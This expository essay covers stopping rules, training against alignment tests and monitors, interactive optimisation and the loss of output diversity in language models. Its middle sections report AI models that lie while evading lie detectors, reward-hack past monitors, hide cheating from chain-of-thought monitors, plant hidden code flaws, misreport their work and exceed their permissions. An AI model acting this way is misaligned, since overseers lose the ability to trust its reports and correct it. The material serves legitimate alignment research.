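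One of their results limits the damage by how much the earlier answers revealed. Suppose an analysis chosen in advance has a probability β of misleading the analyst on a fresh holdout set. If the analyst chooses it after seeing answers that k yes-or-no digits could record, there are at most 2^k possible sets of answers, and the probability of being misled is at most

2^k × β.

A stopping rule that reveals only "pass" or "fail" does well by this measure. A developer who stops at the first pass can reach the twentieth attempt in only one way, by failing nineteen times. The risks of the attempts then add up, so with β = 0.001, twenty attempts carry a risk of at most 2 per cent. If the first failure instead came with a report on ten yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,024 possible reports, and the bound for the second attempt would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Dwork and colleagues used the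 same principle to design a reusable holdout, which gives the analyst only a confirmation when a result holds up and a number with random noise added when it doesn't.

The theorem covers only mistakes that arise because a sample of test questions happened to be unrepresentative. If a test misses a whole type of misbehaviour, new questions of the same kind will miss it too. Following the advice to reveal little also makes the model harder to repair, because the developer needs the same details that make a test less reliable once they are revealed.

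OpenAI faced this choice in September 2026, when it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. OpenAI kept to its stopping rule at some commercial cost. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company then planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. That may well produce a better model than starting afresh would. But if OpenAI checks the result with the same tests, a pass will be weaker evidence than it would have been for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the developers now know what those tests detect.

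### When training on the test is better

A formal reply to MacDermott accepts his arithmetic but argues that holding the test back is not always best. It uses the odds form of the acceptance formula, in which passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by the *likelihood ratio*, T/F, whatever the training method. Training on the test usually lowers this ratio, but it may also raise the share of aligned models. The developer gains if the odds before the test rise by a larger factor than the likelihood ratio falls.

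The table compares MacDermott's developer with two hypothetical developers who train on the test. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2 for both hypothetical developers.

| Method | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Average runs | Accepted models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test back | 10% | 90% | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Train on it, small improvement | 20% | 96% | 48% | 1.7 | 33% |
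| Train on it, large improvement | 40% | 96% | 48% | 1.5 | 57% |

In the second row, training doubles the share of aligned models, but the damage to the test outweighs this gain. In the third row, the share quadruples, and the developer gets a better model from far fewer runs. A developer who can do only one run might prefer even the second row, since a 20 per cent chance of an aligned model is better than 10 per cent.

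MacDermott assumed that the easiest way for a misaligned model to pass is to game the test. According to the reply, this may not be true throughout training. Early on, a model may be too weak to game a test that it could easily game later, just as some tests of character work on children but not on adults. If a model's values settle early and then persist, rewarding good test results at that stage could make the finished model more likely to be aligned, even if the test is useless by the end. Rewarding test results can also make alignment less likely. For example, rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes could favour dishonest models over honest ones with small flaws.

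The reply recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to abandon. This makes sense if the ideas differ a lot in quality. It also means learning from failures, so the developer would need a different test for the final model. The algebra cannot show whether training on a given test helps, because that depends on how much the base rate and the likelihood ratio change.

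### Experiments with held-back judges

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. They made about 65,000 example conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply, and used 5 per cent of them to train a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. Simulated labellers choosing between the replies preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time, but rarely chose a lie that the detector had flagged. A model could therefore score highest by lying in ways the detector missed.

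When models learned from new replies they produced during training, some came to lie more than 85 per cent of the time while evading the detector. Models that learned only from the fixed examples lied less than 25 per cent of the time with realistic detectors. A model that never tries new replies has little chance of finding the detector's blind spots. Models that did try new replies also became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if training kept them close enough to the original model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* puts the shift from evasion to honesty at a detection rate of about 70 to 80 per cent. The original models were already fairly honest, which probably helped.

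A judge kept out of training can still lose much of its accuracy if it shares the weaknesses of the judge used in training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming exercises with a loophole that gave full marks for unsolved problems. A larger language model judged the answers, and the small model lost reward when the judge detected cheating. Most runs still ended in cheating. In three of them, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent over the course of training, and the accuracy of three other language models that had not been used as judges in training fell by between 30 and 34 per cent. These estimates are rough, and Wong and colleagues say that stronger judges or better instructions might have done better.

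Wong and colleagues also simulated judges that knew the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random in 10 or 30 per cent of cases. These simulated judges matched or outperformed real judges that had been at least as accurate before training. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors, because no style of cheating goes undetected more often than another. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training, and developers also need to know whether its errors follow a pattern.

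The researchers also tried the milder step of dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This resembles MacDermott's proposal, but he would discard whole models, whereas here the same model kept learning from every cheat that escaped notice. Dropping answers stopped the model from changing its internal activity to evade detectors that read it, but some runs still learned to cheat in ways those detectors already missed. When language models were the judges, dropping answers brought no benefit.

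In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) penalised a model according to two related automatic measures of suspicious reasoning, with three training runs for each. The typical suspicion score was zero at the end of all six runs, which is all a developer would see with only the training measure to go by. On tests kept out of training, the model cheated on 9 to 16 per cent of its answers in three runs and on 88 to 94 per cent in the other three. Runs with the same settings, differing only in their random starting values, fell into both groups. Six runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that a perfect score on the trained measure is compatible with either.

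### The debate over written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought* (CoT), and developers often use automatic monitors to search it for signs of cheating or deception. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether to use those monitors in training.

Developers have reason not to train on a model's reasoning, because it may be the best evidence they have of what the model is trying to do. In an OpenAI experiment, penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to cheat without mentioning it. Bronson Schoen argues that developers need at least one detector that they have never trained against. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check its internal activity. If a developer trains on the internal activity as well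 and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may only have learned to hide it, and the developer has no untrained detector left to check.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cautiously defends training against monitors, arguing that developers already train on proxies, such as people's ratings of outputs, and that current models have turned out fairly well aligned. The post also questions how far the OpenAI result applies. The monitor in that experiment saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so hiding the intention was the easiest way to avoid the penalty. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to plant hidden flaws in software. The model used its reasoning to get past either a code monitor or a reasoning monitor alone, but not both together. The post favours training on several different monitors, keeping others for evaluation, and responding to a detected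 fault by teaching the principle behind the correct behaviour, not just penalising the fault.

Commenters objected most strongly to the author's suggestion that developers might train on all of the monitors if they were varied enough. They replied that without a held-back test, nobody could know whether the variety was sufficient. The author answered that people can also reason about what a training method is likely to teach, but admitted that such intuitions are unreliable. The experiments support the commenters, because a developer could not have identified which runs had gone wrong from Zhou and Tao's scores.

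A developer who decides to hold a monitor back from training may still train against it by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a technical error let the reward system see the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller leak. The post suggests that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward system would probably have found the larger error. A sample of that size would miss an 8 per cent leak only about once in 4,000 tries, but it would almost always miss the smaller leak, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

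It is unclear how much harm this did. One commenter pointed out that the larger leak affected office work, computer use and some science tasks, where the reward should depend on the result, not the reasoning. Another replied that a reward model would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat, even on such tasks. One contributor to the post suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause.

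### When the held-back judge is a person

A company may give the final decision to a person who took no part in training. That person is less independent than they seem if the model has already trained on the approval of thousands of other people. Anything that reliably misleads those raters, such as a confident tone, is likely to mislead the final judge too. Wong and colleagues held back judges that were different language models from the one used in training, and the accuracy of these judges still fell by more than half as much as the training judge's. The experiments included no comparable measurement for people, but a final judge with different expertise, or with evidence the raters never saw, should share fewer of their errors.

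People also reveal more than automatic tests do. A test can return a single word, but a person who rejects a model that took months to train will have to explain why, and the explanation tells the developers what to change. By the reasoning of Dwork and colleagues, a few paragraphs of criticism can make a held-back reviewer useless as an independent check after one round. A company could keep a second reviewer who doesn't hear the first one's objections and gives only a verdict, but it would need to replace that reviewer whenever the verdict came with reasons.

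A person's error rate can also change. A reviewer who has rejected four models knows what a fifth rejection would cost the company, and may feel pressure to accept the next one. If that pressure doubled the false acceptance rate in MacDermott's example from 10 to 20 per cent, 33 per cent of accepted models would be aligned instead of 50 per cent. Developers could hardly measure such a change in someone who judges a few models a year, though they could in someone who judges hundreds of slogans.

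Unlike a fixed test, a human reviewer can look for something new. Retraining can adapt a model to questions that stay the same from run to run, but not to a question the reviewer first thinks of after training has ended. To benefit from this, a company has to give the reviewer time to investigate the model and the authority to reject it for a fault that no existing test covers.

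## Optimisation programs that stop when the user is satisfied

Unlike the correctness of a sum, the quality of a delivery plan depends partly on what its user wants. Planners and engineers often have conflicting aims, such as low cost and fast delivery, and choosing the right compromise requires knowing how much each aim matters to the person deciding. *Interactive multi-objective optimisation* programs propose a compromise and ask the user what should change, repeating until the user is satisfied. A false acceptance happens here when a user accepts a compromise they would have rejected had they known what else was available.

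### A delivery plan in three rounds

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a program of the same name that lets users state their wishes in ordinary language. A language model translates each request into settings for a conventional optimisation program, which then finds a plan. The paper gives a small example with 14 delivery plans, each with a total cost and an average delivery time.

Four of the 14 plans are never worth choosing. For instance, one costs €15,000 and takes 35 minutes, while another takes the same time and costs €14,000. The other ten are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no available plan improves on them in one respect without being worse in another. Choosing among them requires judging how much a minute is worth.

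| Cost | Average delivery time | Shown to the user |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 30 minutes | never |
| €25,000 | 34 minutes | round 2 |
| €14,000 | 35 minutes | round 3 |
| €9,000 | 36 minutes | round 1 |
| €8,000 | 37 minutes | never |
| €6,000 | 38 minutes | never |
| €5,000.50 | 39 minutes | never |
| €5,000.40 | 40 minutes | never |
| €5,000.20 | 45 minutes | never |
| €5,000.00 | 49 minutes | never |

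The user cannot see this list. In the first round the user asked for a plan that balanced both aims equally, and the program proposed the €9,000 plan. The user saved it and asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. When the program offered the €25,000 plan, the user objected that the cost had risen too much and asked for something in between. The program then proposed the €14,000 plan, which the user also saved before asking for a summary. A user who stops here has seen three of the ten plans and doesn't know that a €6,000 plan would give an average delivery time of 38 minutes.

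The program also applied a weighting that the user never saw. To balance the aims equally, it rescaled them so that the full range of costs, €96,000, counted as much as the full range of times, 20 minutes, which values a minute at €4,800. The €14,000 plan therefore scores slightly worse than the €9,000 one, because it saves one minute for an extra €5,000.

*Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) describes the steps that most interactive methods share. The program works out the best and worst values of each aim and shows a starting solution. It then asks for the user's wishes and proposes a new solution, repeating this until the user wants to stop. Older programs expect the wishes in a fixed form. Some ask for a target for each aim, which researchers, like Simon, call an aspiration level. Others ask the user to sort the aims into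 those that should improve, those that should stay the same and those that may get worse.

A planner could avoid this by fixing a price per minute in advance and letting the computer find the cheapest plan overall. But users may not know their price beforehand, and some reasonable plans aren't the cheapest overall at any price. The €8,000 plan beats the €9,000 one only if a minute is worth less than €1,000, and it beats the €6,000 one only if a minute is worth more than €2,000. No price meets both conditions, so the computer would never choose the €8,000 plan, though a user might well like it best.

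### Convergence tests and the user's own decision

A program can also decide mathematically when to stop. Suppose the user's answers imply that a minute is worth €6,000. If the program adds €6,000 per minute to the cost of each plan, the total is €224,000 for the €14,000 plan, €225,000 for the €9,000 plan and more for every other plan. The program can stop at the €14,000 plan, because no other plan would suit this user better. In larger problems, a *convergence test* estimates how much further rounds could improve the result by the user's standards, and ends the search when the estimate is small enough.

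Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021) point out in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* that the proofs behind such methods assume all the user's answers follow one underlying scale of value. A user who prefers the €9,000 plan in one round and the €14,000 plan in the next breaks this assumption.

The alternative is to let users stop when they like. Miettinen and colleagues prefer this because people form their preferences while they learn what is possible. They recommend paying attention to "psychological convergence", meaning that the user becomes convinced of a solution. On this view, a change of mind that a convergence test would treat as an inconsistency may show that the user has learnt something. Even when an automatic rule ends the search, they want the program to check that the user agrees.

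However, they also list tiredness among the usual reasons for stopping, and the program receives the same signal from a tired user as from a convinced one. Afsar and colleagues say that a decision to stop should mean that the user has learnt enough to be sure that nothing significantly better is available, but the program usually cannot check this.

### Two rounds and a change of mind

Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, observed 72 management students in Helsinki using a program of this kind. The students first chose one of 33 washing machines by price, washing time and electricity use. They then chose one of 43 real homes from newspaper advertisements by price, location, size, number of rooms and condition. Many were looking for a flat, and the researchers promised them more details of the home they picked.

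In each round a student entered a target for each criterion. The program showed a series of efficient options leading from the current choice towards those targets, and the student picked a favourite. Students could continue as long as they wanted, but on average they stopped after 1.9 rounds for the washing machines and 2.3 for the homes.

Many also contradicted themselves in that short time. In the washing machine task, 32 per cent of students reversed an earlier preference between two options, and in the home task 18 per cent did. One student, shown several machines together, chose a $473 model with a 65-minute wash over a $395 model with a 76-minute wash. When both machines appeared again in the next round, the student chose the cheaper one.

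The researchers first suspected that these students hadn't taken the task seriously. Then two of the researchers tried the program and contradicted themselves as well. Only six students contradicted themselves in both tasks, so the reversals don't seem to come from a few careless people. Korhonen and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have found two options equally good, since the program made them pick one. They doubted that the students were merely exploring, because two rounds leave little time for it.

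The experiment also supports letting people choose without a formula. In the washing machine task, 42 of the 72 students ended with a machine that no fixed weighting of price, time and electricity would have put clearly first. Such machines made up a similar proportion of the efficient options, so the students neither sought them out nor avoided them. In the home task, which the students cared about more, only 4 of 71 final choices were of this kind.

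### Why the starting point matters

Korhonen and colleagues explain the short sessions by *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Moving from one Pareto-optimal option to another always means giving something up, so a loss-averse user tends to stay with the current one. For example, a user choosing a delivery plan might value a minute at €6,000 but count every loss double. At the €9,000 plan, gaining a minute for another €5,000 feels like gaining €6,000 and losing €10,000, so the user stays. The user also stays at the €14,000 plan, because going back would save €5,000 but lose a minute, which feels like losing €12,000. The same applies at the €25,000 plan, where going back would save €11,000 but also lose a minute.

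The user would settle on whichever of these three plans the program showed first. Without loss aversion, the user would move to the €14,000 plan from either of the others. The user may feel satisfied in every case, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same plan from a different start.

The students' choices fit this explanation but don't prove it. The researchers tested 45 students who had completed enough rounds in the home task, and 39 made choices consistent with a simple model of loss aversion. But the choices of 19 of these 39 also fit a model in which gains and losses count equally. Korhonen and colleagues say tiredness does not explain the rapid stopping, which is plausible for sessions of two rounds, but they report no measurements of tiredness.

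Two of the researchers, Korhonen and Wallenius, later drew on their own observations in *Behavioral Issues in MCDM* (1997) to discuss how people behave when using programs for multiple-criteria decision making (MCDM). According to Ceyhan's summary of the paper, they report that sessions often end after a few rounds and suggest that users may be satisfied, tired or more sensitive to losses than to gains. They also found that users make mistakes, return to options they had discarded, and may make different choices depending on where they start and what they see along the way.

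*Anchoring*, in which an early value pulls later judgements towards itself, can produce the same dependence on the starting point. Afsar and colleagues surveyed 48 experiments on interactive methods and found only one that measured anchoring. It compared the distance between users' starting points and their final solutions, and concluded that the starting point influenced the result. All the Helsinki students began with the same washing machine, so the size of any such effect can't be estimated from their choices.

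None of the 48 experiments measured whether a method kept users from stopping too early. Six measured how satisfied or confident users were with the final solution. The researchers often played the user themselves and declared a solution final. The field has therefore relied on user satisfaction to end searches, with little evidence that satisfaction is a reliable sign to stop.

Korhonen and colleagues recommend starting the search from several points so that users can compare the results. They also advise designing the program to make good progress in the first few rounds, because users will not wait for fifty rounds.

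### Starting from the worst case

The NAUTILUS methods are designed to remove the losses. They begin at the *nadir point*, which combines the worst value of each aim among the Pareto-optimal solutions. For the delivery plans, this would be €100,000 and 49 minutes. No such plan exists, and nobody would want it, so users have little reason to become attached to it. From there, each step improves every aim.

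*E-NAUTILUS* (Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues, 2015) describes a version for problems in which each calculation takes a long time. The computer finds a broad set of good solutions before the user starts. The user then decides how many rounds to take and how many options to see in each. In each round, the program shows that many points, all better than the current one in every respect, and the user picks one to continue from. The user reaches a real solution only in the last round.

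In the delivery example, the first half of a session might take the user halfway from the nadir point to the €9,000 plan, to a point at €54,500 and 42.5 minutes. Both figures have improved, but without going back, the user can no longer reach the 30-minute plan, which costs more than €54,500, or the two slowest plans. Each further step rules out more plans. The program shows the range of results still available from each point, so users can see what they are about to exclude.

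The user still trades speed against cost, but does so by choosing between larger and smaller gains. This should make loss aversion less of an obstacle, although a user who regrets an early choice has to give up gains to go back. Early choices matter a great deal, and users make them when they know least about the problem.

Students in the Helsinki experiment stopped when they were content, whereas an E-NAUTILUS session normally runs for the number of rounds the user set at the start. Stopping at the first pleasant point would make no sense, because the early points are deliberately poor and may not be achievable. Ruiz and colleagues demonstrated the method on one engineering problem, improving the efficiency of equipment in power plants. One demonstration isn't enough to establish whether people choose better this way than with a program that lets them stop at will.

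### Measuring confidence by how soon people stop

Some researchers have recently treated early stopping as a good sign. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested Active-C-MoSH, a program in which users set a desired value and an absolute limit for each aim. The program searches within those limits and also checks whether relaxing one slightly would reveal a much better option. This check is meant to reassure users that they haven't overlooked something better.

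To measure that reassurance, Chen and colleagues introduced *iteration stop efficiency*. If a user stops after M rounds and the first good option appeared in round G, the score is

1 − (M − G)/M,

which simplifies to G/M. Someone who sees a good option in round 3 and stops in round 4 scores 0.75, while someone who continues until round 10 scores 0.3. The measure assumes that confident users stop soon after seeing something good enough, and that doubtful users keep looking in case they have missed something.

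Users who are loss-averse, tired or anchored on an early option would also stop soon, and the score can't distinguish them from confident users. It is also undefined for users who stop before seeing any good option, because G then doesn't exist, yet these are the users whose satisfaction is most misleading. A slow program can still score well, because a user who sees the first good option in round 10 and stops at once scores 1.

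In the study, 21 participants chose AI-generated magazine covers to match a brief that specified a balance between realism and vivid colour. At first, their stop efficiency was not significantly higher with Active-C-MoSH than with three simpler methods. After four trials in a row with the program, they averaged 0.82, significantly higher than with the other methods. But they had practised only with Active-C-MoSH, so some of the difference may be due to practice. In a more direct comparison, the full program scored 0.80, against 0.62 for a version without the check for overlooked options. Participants said they trusted the program more than the alternatives but found it more demanding.

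A separate test provides better evidence about the quality of the results because it didn't depend on how confident the expert felt, though it covered only three cases. The expert used the program to plan radiation treatment for past cases of cervical cancer, with 30 minutes for each. Chen and colleagues compared these plans with ones that clinicians had already approved. On a combined score that sets the approved plans at 1, the expert's plans averaged 1.11 with Active-C-MoSH and about 0.8 with the simpler methods.

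### What a satisfied user leaves unexplored

Ceyhan measured how much worse the final choice is when a search stops early, using a language model in place of the user. The model used ParetoChat to search for its preferred solution, and a hidden formula scored every proposal it saw. Because Ceyhan knew the formula, he could calculate how far each final choice was from the best one. The model's instructions were to continue until it was satisfied or had run out of ideas, for at most 15 rounds.

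In one set of problems, the stand-in had to choose items for a bag of limited capacity while balancing three aims. It stopped after 7.5 rounds on average and found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs. When Ceyhan told it to complete at least 15 rounds, it averaged 13.4 and found the best solution in 9 of 30. With four aims, the number of runs that found the best solution rose only from 5 to 7.

The early stops did less damage than these counts suggest. In the three-aim problems, the stand-in's choice was on average 4 per cent of the way from the best Pareto-optimal solution to the worst when it stopped at will, and just under 2 per cent when it had to continue. Many users would accept that loss to avoid six more rounds. Ceyhan defends satisficing on similar grounds, and adds that real preferences may be incomplete and may change during the search, so a fixed formula can't capture everything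 that makes a choice acceptable.

Besides running more rounds, a program can show more solutions in each one. An older method that asks for targets and shows several solutions in each round found the best solution in 7 of 30 runs of the three-aim problems, after only 6.5 rounds. The stand-in for the user examined about 18 solutions with that method, compared with 6 in ParetoChat. A human user would have to compare them all, but would also get a better idea of what they were giving up. The experiment can't show how people would cope with either demand, because its stand-in wasn't designed to get tired or to dislike losses.

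Users can also stop early because the program has misled them about what is possible. Ceyhan describes a session that used past data from Just Eat Takeaway, a food-delivery company, to assign 449 orders to 284 couriers. The user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay, and the program returned a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes. The user asked for the minimum again and got the same plan. A third request reduced the delay to 285 minutes. The program had been giving some weight to other aims, and it put delay strictly first only when the user named the mathematical method for doing so.

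That method didn't reduce the delay further, so the misunderstanding did little harm here. However, a user who stopped after the second request would have believed that 288 minutes was the minimum. ParetoChat shows how it translated each request, so an expert can notice such mistakes. But it was built for people who would rather not learn the mathematics, and they may not recognise an error in the translation.

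### Breeding designs by choosing favourites

In *interactive evolution*, the user chooses among examples instead of stating wishes. The program shows a screen of pictures or designs, the user picks the most promising ones, and the program fills the next screen with altered copies and combinations of them. The user stops when something on the screen is good enough to keep. Because each choice shapes the next screen, the program is an adaptive generator.

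Because a person judges the results, the method can prevent some forms of reward hacking. Powers, Pell and Bongard, in *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, give the example of simulated robots scored on how high they jump. A search may find movements that make the simulation unstable and fling parts of the robot into the air. These movements score well, but a person watching would see at once that the robot hadn't jumped.

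People can look at only a limited number of candidates, however, while an automatic search can easily test thousands. Someone who views 15 pictures on each of 20 screens has seen 300, and may be bored well before the end. Powers and colleagues name human error and fatigue as common problems that have kept interactive evolution from scaling up.

They tried to make better use of the user's attention by asking only which of two candidates is better. The program places each new candidate in a ranking by comparing it with a few earlier ones. Ranking 5,000 candidates, the number in each of their searches, would still take more than 50,000 comparisons. At five seconds each, these would take one person about 75 hours.

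Powers and colleagues used simulated judges to test 13 search methods on 24 standard problems. When the judges were always right, nearly all the searches did at least as well as those that could read the true score directly. When the judges were right 95 per cent of the time, 34 per cent of the combinations of method and problem did significantly worse. Small error rates add up because placing a candidate can take a dozen comparisons, and the chance of getting all twelve right is only 0.95^12, or 54 per cent.

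The simulated judges made more mistakes than people would when one candidate was clearly better. But their mistakes were random, which made them less harmful than a consistent bias. A person who always favours bright colours, for example, would push the whole population towards them.

### How one designer's choice narrows the search

Cortellessa, Diaz-Pace and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Interactions in Multi-Objective Optimization of Software Architectures*, measured how much a person's choice narrows an evolutionary search. Their program searched for ways to reorganise two software systems, one for booking train tickets and one for running shops. The aim was to improve speed and reliability while limiting the effort needed for the changes and the number of known design faults.

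The automatic version ran for 100 rounds. The interactive version paused after 50, sorted its best designs into four groups and showed a typical member of each. A person picked one, and the search spent the remaining 50 rounds developing it. In the main experiment, two of the researchers made the choices and followed two different picks for each system.

The table shows how many Pareto-optimal designs each search produced. The last two columns compare the searches on all four aims.

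| System and pick | Automatic search | Interactive search | Interactive designs the automatic search matched or beat | Automatic designs the interactive search matched or beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train tickets, first pick | 14 | 2 | 0% | 21% |
| Train tickets, second pick | 14 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Shops, first pick | 89 | 13 | 92% | 0% |
| Shops, second pick | 89 | 30 | 73% | 1% |

Every pick reduced the number of designs, partly because each design in the experiment consisted of up to four changes to the original system, and the pick fixed the first two. Cortellessa and colleagues regard the loss of variety as intended, since the designer wanted to concentrate the search on a particular kind of solution.

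Interaction also led to designs that the automatic search had missed. With the first pick for the train-ticket system, both final designs were new, and between them they matched or beat 3 of the automatic search's 14 designs. For the shop, the automatic search had already found designs at least as good as most of those produced with interaction. By these four measures, a pick halfway through sometimes led to better designs, but more often it only led to fewer. The designer may still prefer the smaller set, because the four aims count equally in these measures but may not matter equally to the designer.

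In a separate study, 14 people, most of them doctoral students, explored designs for the train-ticket system. They could return to an earlier point and pick a different group, which the main experiment didn't allow. They were satisfied with the designs they explored and with the way the program let them choose, but disagreed about how it compared with a fully automatic search. Their satisfaction is hard to interpret because each person could look at only a small fraction of the program's more than 41,000 possible designs.

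### Picbreeder

The website Picbreeder, which Kenneth Stanley and colleagues launched in 2007, let many people share one evolutionary search. A small network of mathematical functions generated each picture, and visitors bred new pictures by choosing favourites from a screen of 15. Anyone who was satisfied with a picture could publish it, and other visitors could then breed different pictures from it.

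One person's approval therefore ended a session but not the search. A visitor who got tired after 20 screens left a picture that the next visitor could build on, so a long series of sessions could go much further than one person's patience allowed. Visitors also had different tastes, so a picture that one of them considered finished could lead to several unrelated ones. In a well-known case, Stanley started from another visitor's picture of an alien face, noticed that its eyes were starting to look like wheels, and had a picture of a car a few generations later.

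In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley tested whether a direct search could find the same kinds of pictures. They gave the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder pictures that visitors had bred as targets, and scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. The algorithm usually failed to reproduce them. A picture's ancestors often look nothing like it, as when a car descends from an alien face, so a search that rewards resemblance discards the candidates that would lead to the target.

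The comparison favours Picbreeder in one way, because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that its visitors had already found. A new group of visitors starting from the beginning would probably not arrive at the same car either, so people who need a particular result cannot rely on this method. Picbreeder was good at producing varied, interesting pictures, and it depended on visitors who approved different things and could reopen each other's finished searches.

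## Accepting a language model's draft and the loss of variety

Unlike Picbreeder's visitors, people who ask a language model for a draft usually work alone and can't see what the same model has written for others. Taking the first acceptable draft saves each of them time, but many of them may end up with the same one.

Suppose a model has four ideas for a bakery slogan, all equally good. It offers them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and every bakery owner takes the first idea they see. The probability that two owners get the same idea is

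0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42.

If the four ideas were equally likely, the probability would be 0.25. Accepting any one of these slogans, judged on its own, is not a false acceptance. But if the two bakeries are on the same street, the second owner has a slogan that a rival already uses.

Finding a different idea can take many draws. An owner needs ten draws on average to see a particular one of the two rarest ideas, and about 16 to see all four ideas. After five draws, there is still a 59 per cent chance that that rare idea hasn't appeared.

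This kind of sameness has at least three causes. Users stop before they see rarer ideas, training on human preferences has already made the model more likely to produce common ones, and people tend to prefer familiar text.

### Writers who stop early

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some writers had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8 per cent higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, a measure that included the story's chance of being published.

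The stories written with access to AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared them using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised a story's average similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The increase is small but not trivial, since the scores of all the stories written without AI fell within a range of about 8 points.

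Writers who could request up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average, and only a quarter requested all five. These numbers are consistent with writers stopping early, but they don't show that stopping early made the stories alike. The stories were about equally similar whether writers could request one idea or five, and the experiment didn't assign anyone to stop early or late.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors and explained them. Some worked without AI, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and its explanation, and others invented the metaphor themselves before the AI suggested an explanation. Metaphors were significantly more alike when the AI suggested them, while those that people invented before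 getting AI help were about as varied as those written without AI. When the comparison included the explanations, the writing in both AI groups was more uniform than in the group without AI.

So variety was lost in whatever part of the work people took from the model. Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest how this happens. Most participants recalled accepting a suggestion mainly because they broadly agreed with it, which is a much weaker test than whether they would have written it themselves. Some applied the stricter test and rejected suggestions that didn't match their own experience. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) reports that the number of new ideas depended much more on how actively people took part than on which of two AI tools they used. But people who engage actively may have more ideas anyway,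 so this comparison can't show how much a passive user would gain from searching longer.

### What training removes

Asking for more drafts won't help much if a model almost never produces the rarer ideas. *SimpleStrat* describes a model that chose "rock" in 99 out of 100 games of rock, paper, scissors. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked for a choice in which every option should be equally likely, more than 94 per cent of requests produced the same option.

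Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF causes such narrowing. They compared it with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. A small Llama model trained each way wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF version's summaries were better but much more alike, in both wording and meaning. They did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, based on how often the summaries implied or contradicted each other. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference either, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures don't suit longer answers.

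RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. In these experiments, raising that penalty made the summaries worse and less varied, although a developer might hope it would restore variety.

Later work found that much of the loss comes before training on preferences. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poems from successive versions of a large open model. The score was 45 per cent for the *base model*, which had only learned to predict text. It fell to 21 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and to 11 per cent after training on preferences.

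Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training on 15 kinds of task. One line of models first learned to imitate reasoning from two other language models, and lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning. Preference training then removed only 4 per cent more. A second line first learned from a broader set of examples and lost 38 per cent, but preference training removed another 23 per cent. Both lines finished with little more than a third of the original variety. Language models judged some of the preferences, so these figures show the effect of preference training in general, not of human taste.

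Six other versions skipped both stages and learned directly from automatic rewards. They kept 93 per cent of the variety on average but solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for the finished reasoning model. A developer who wants variety therefore can't simply leave out the stages that reduce it.

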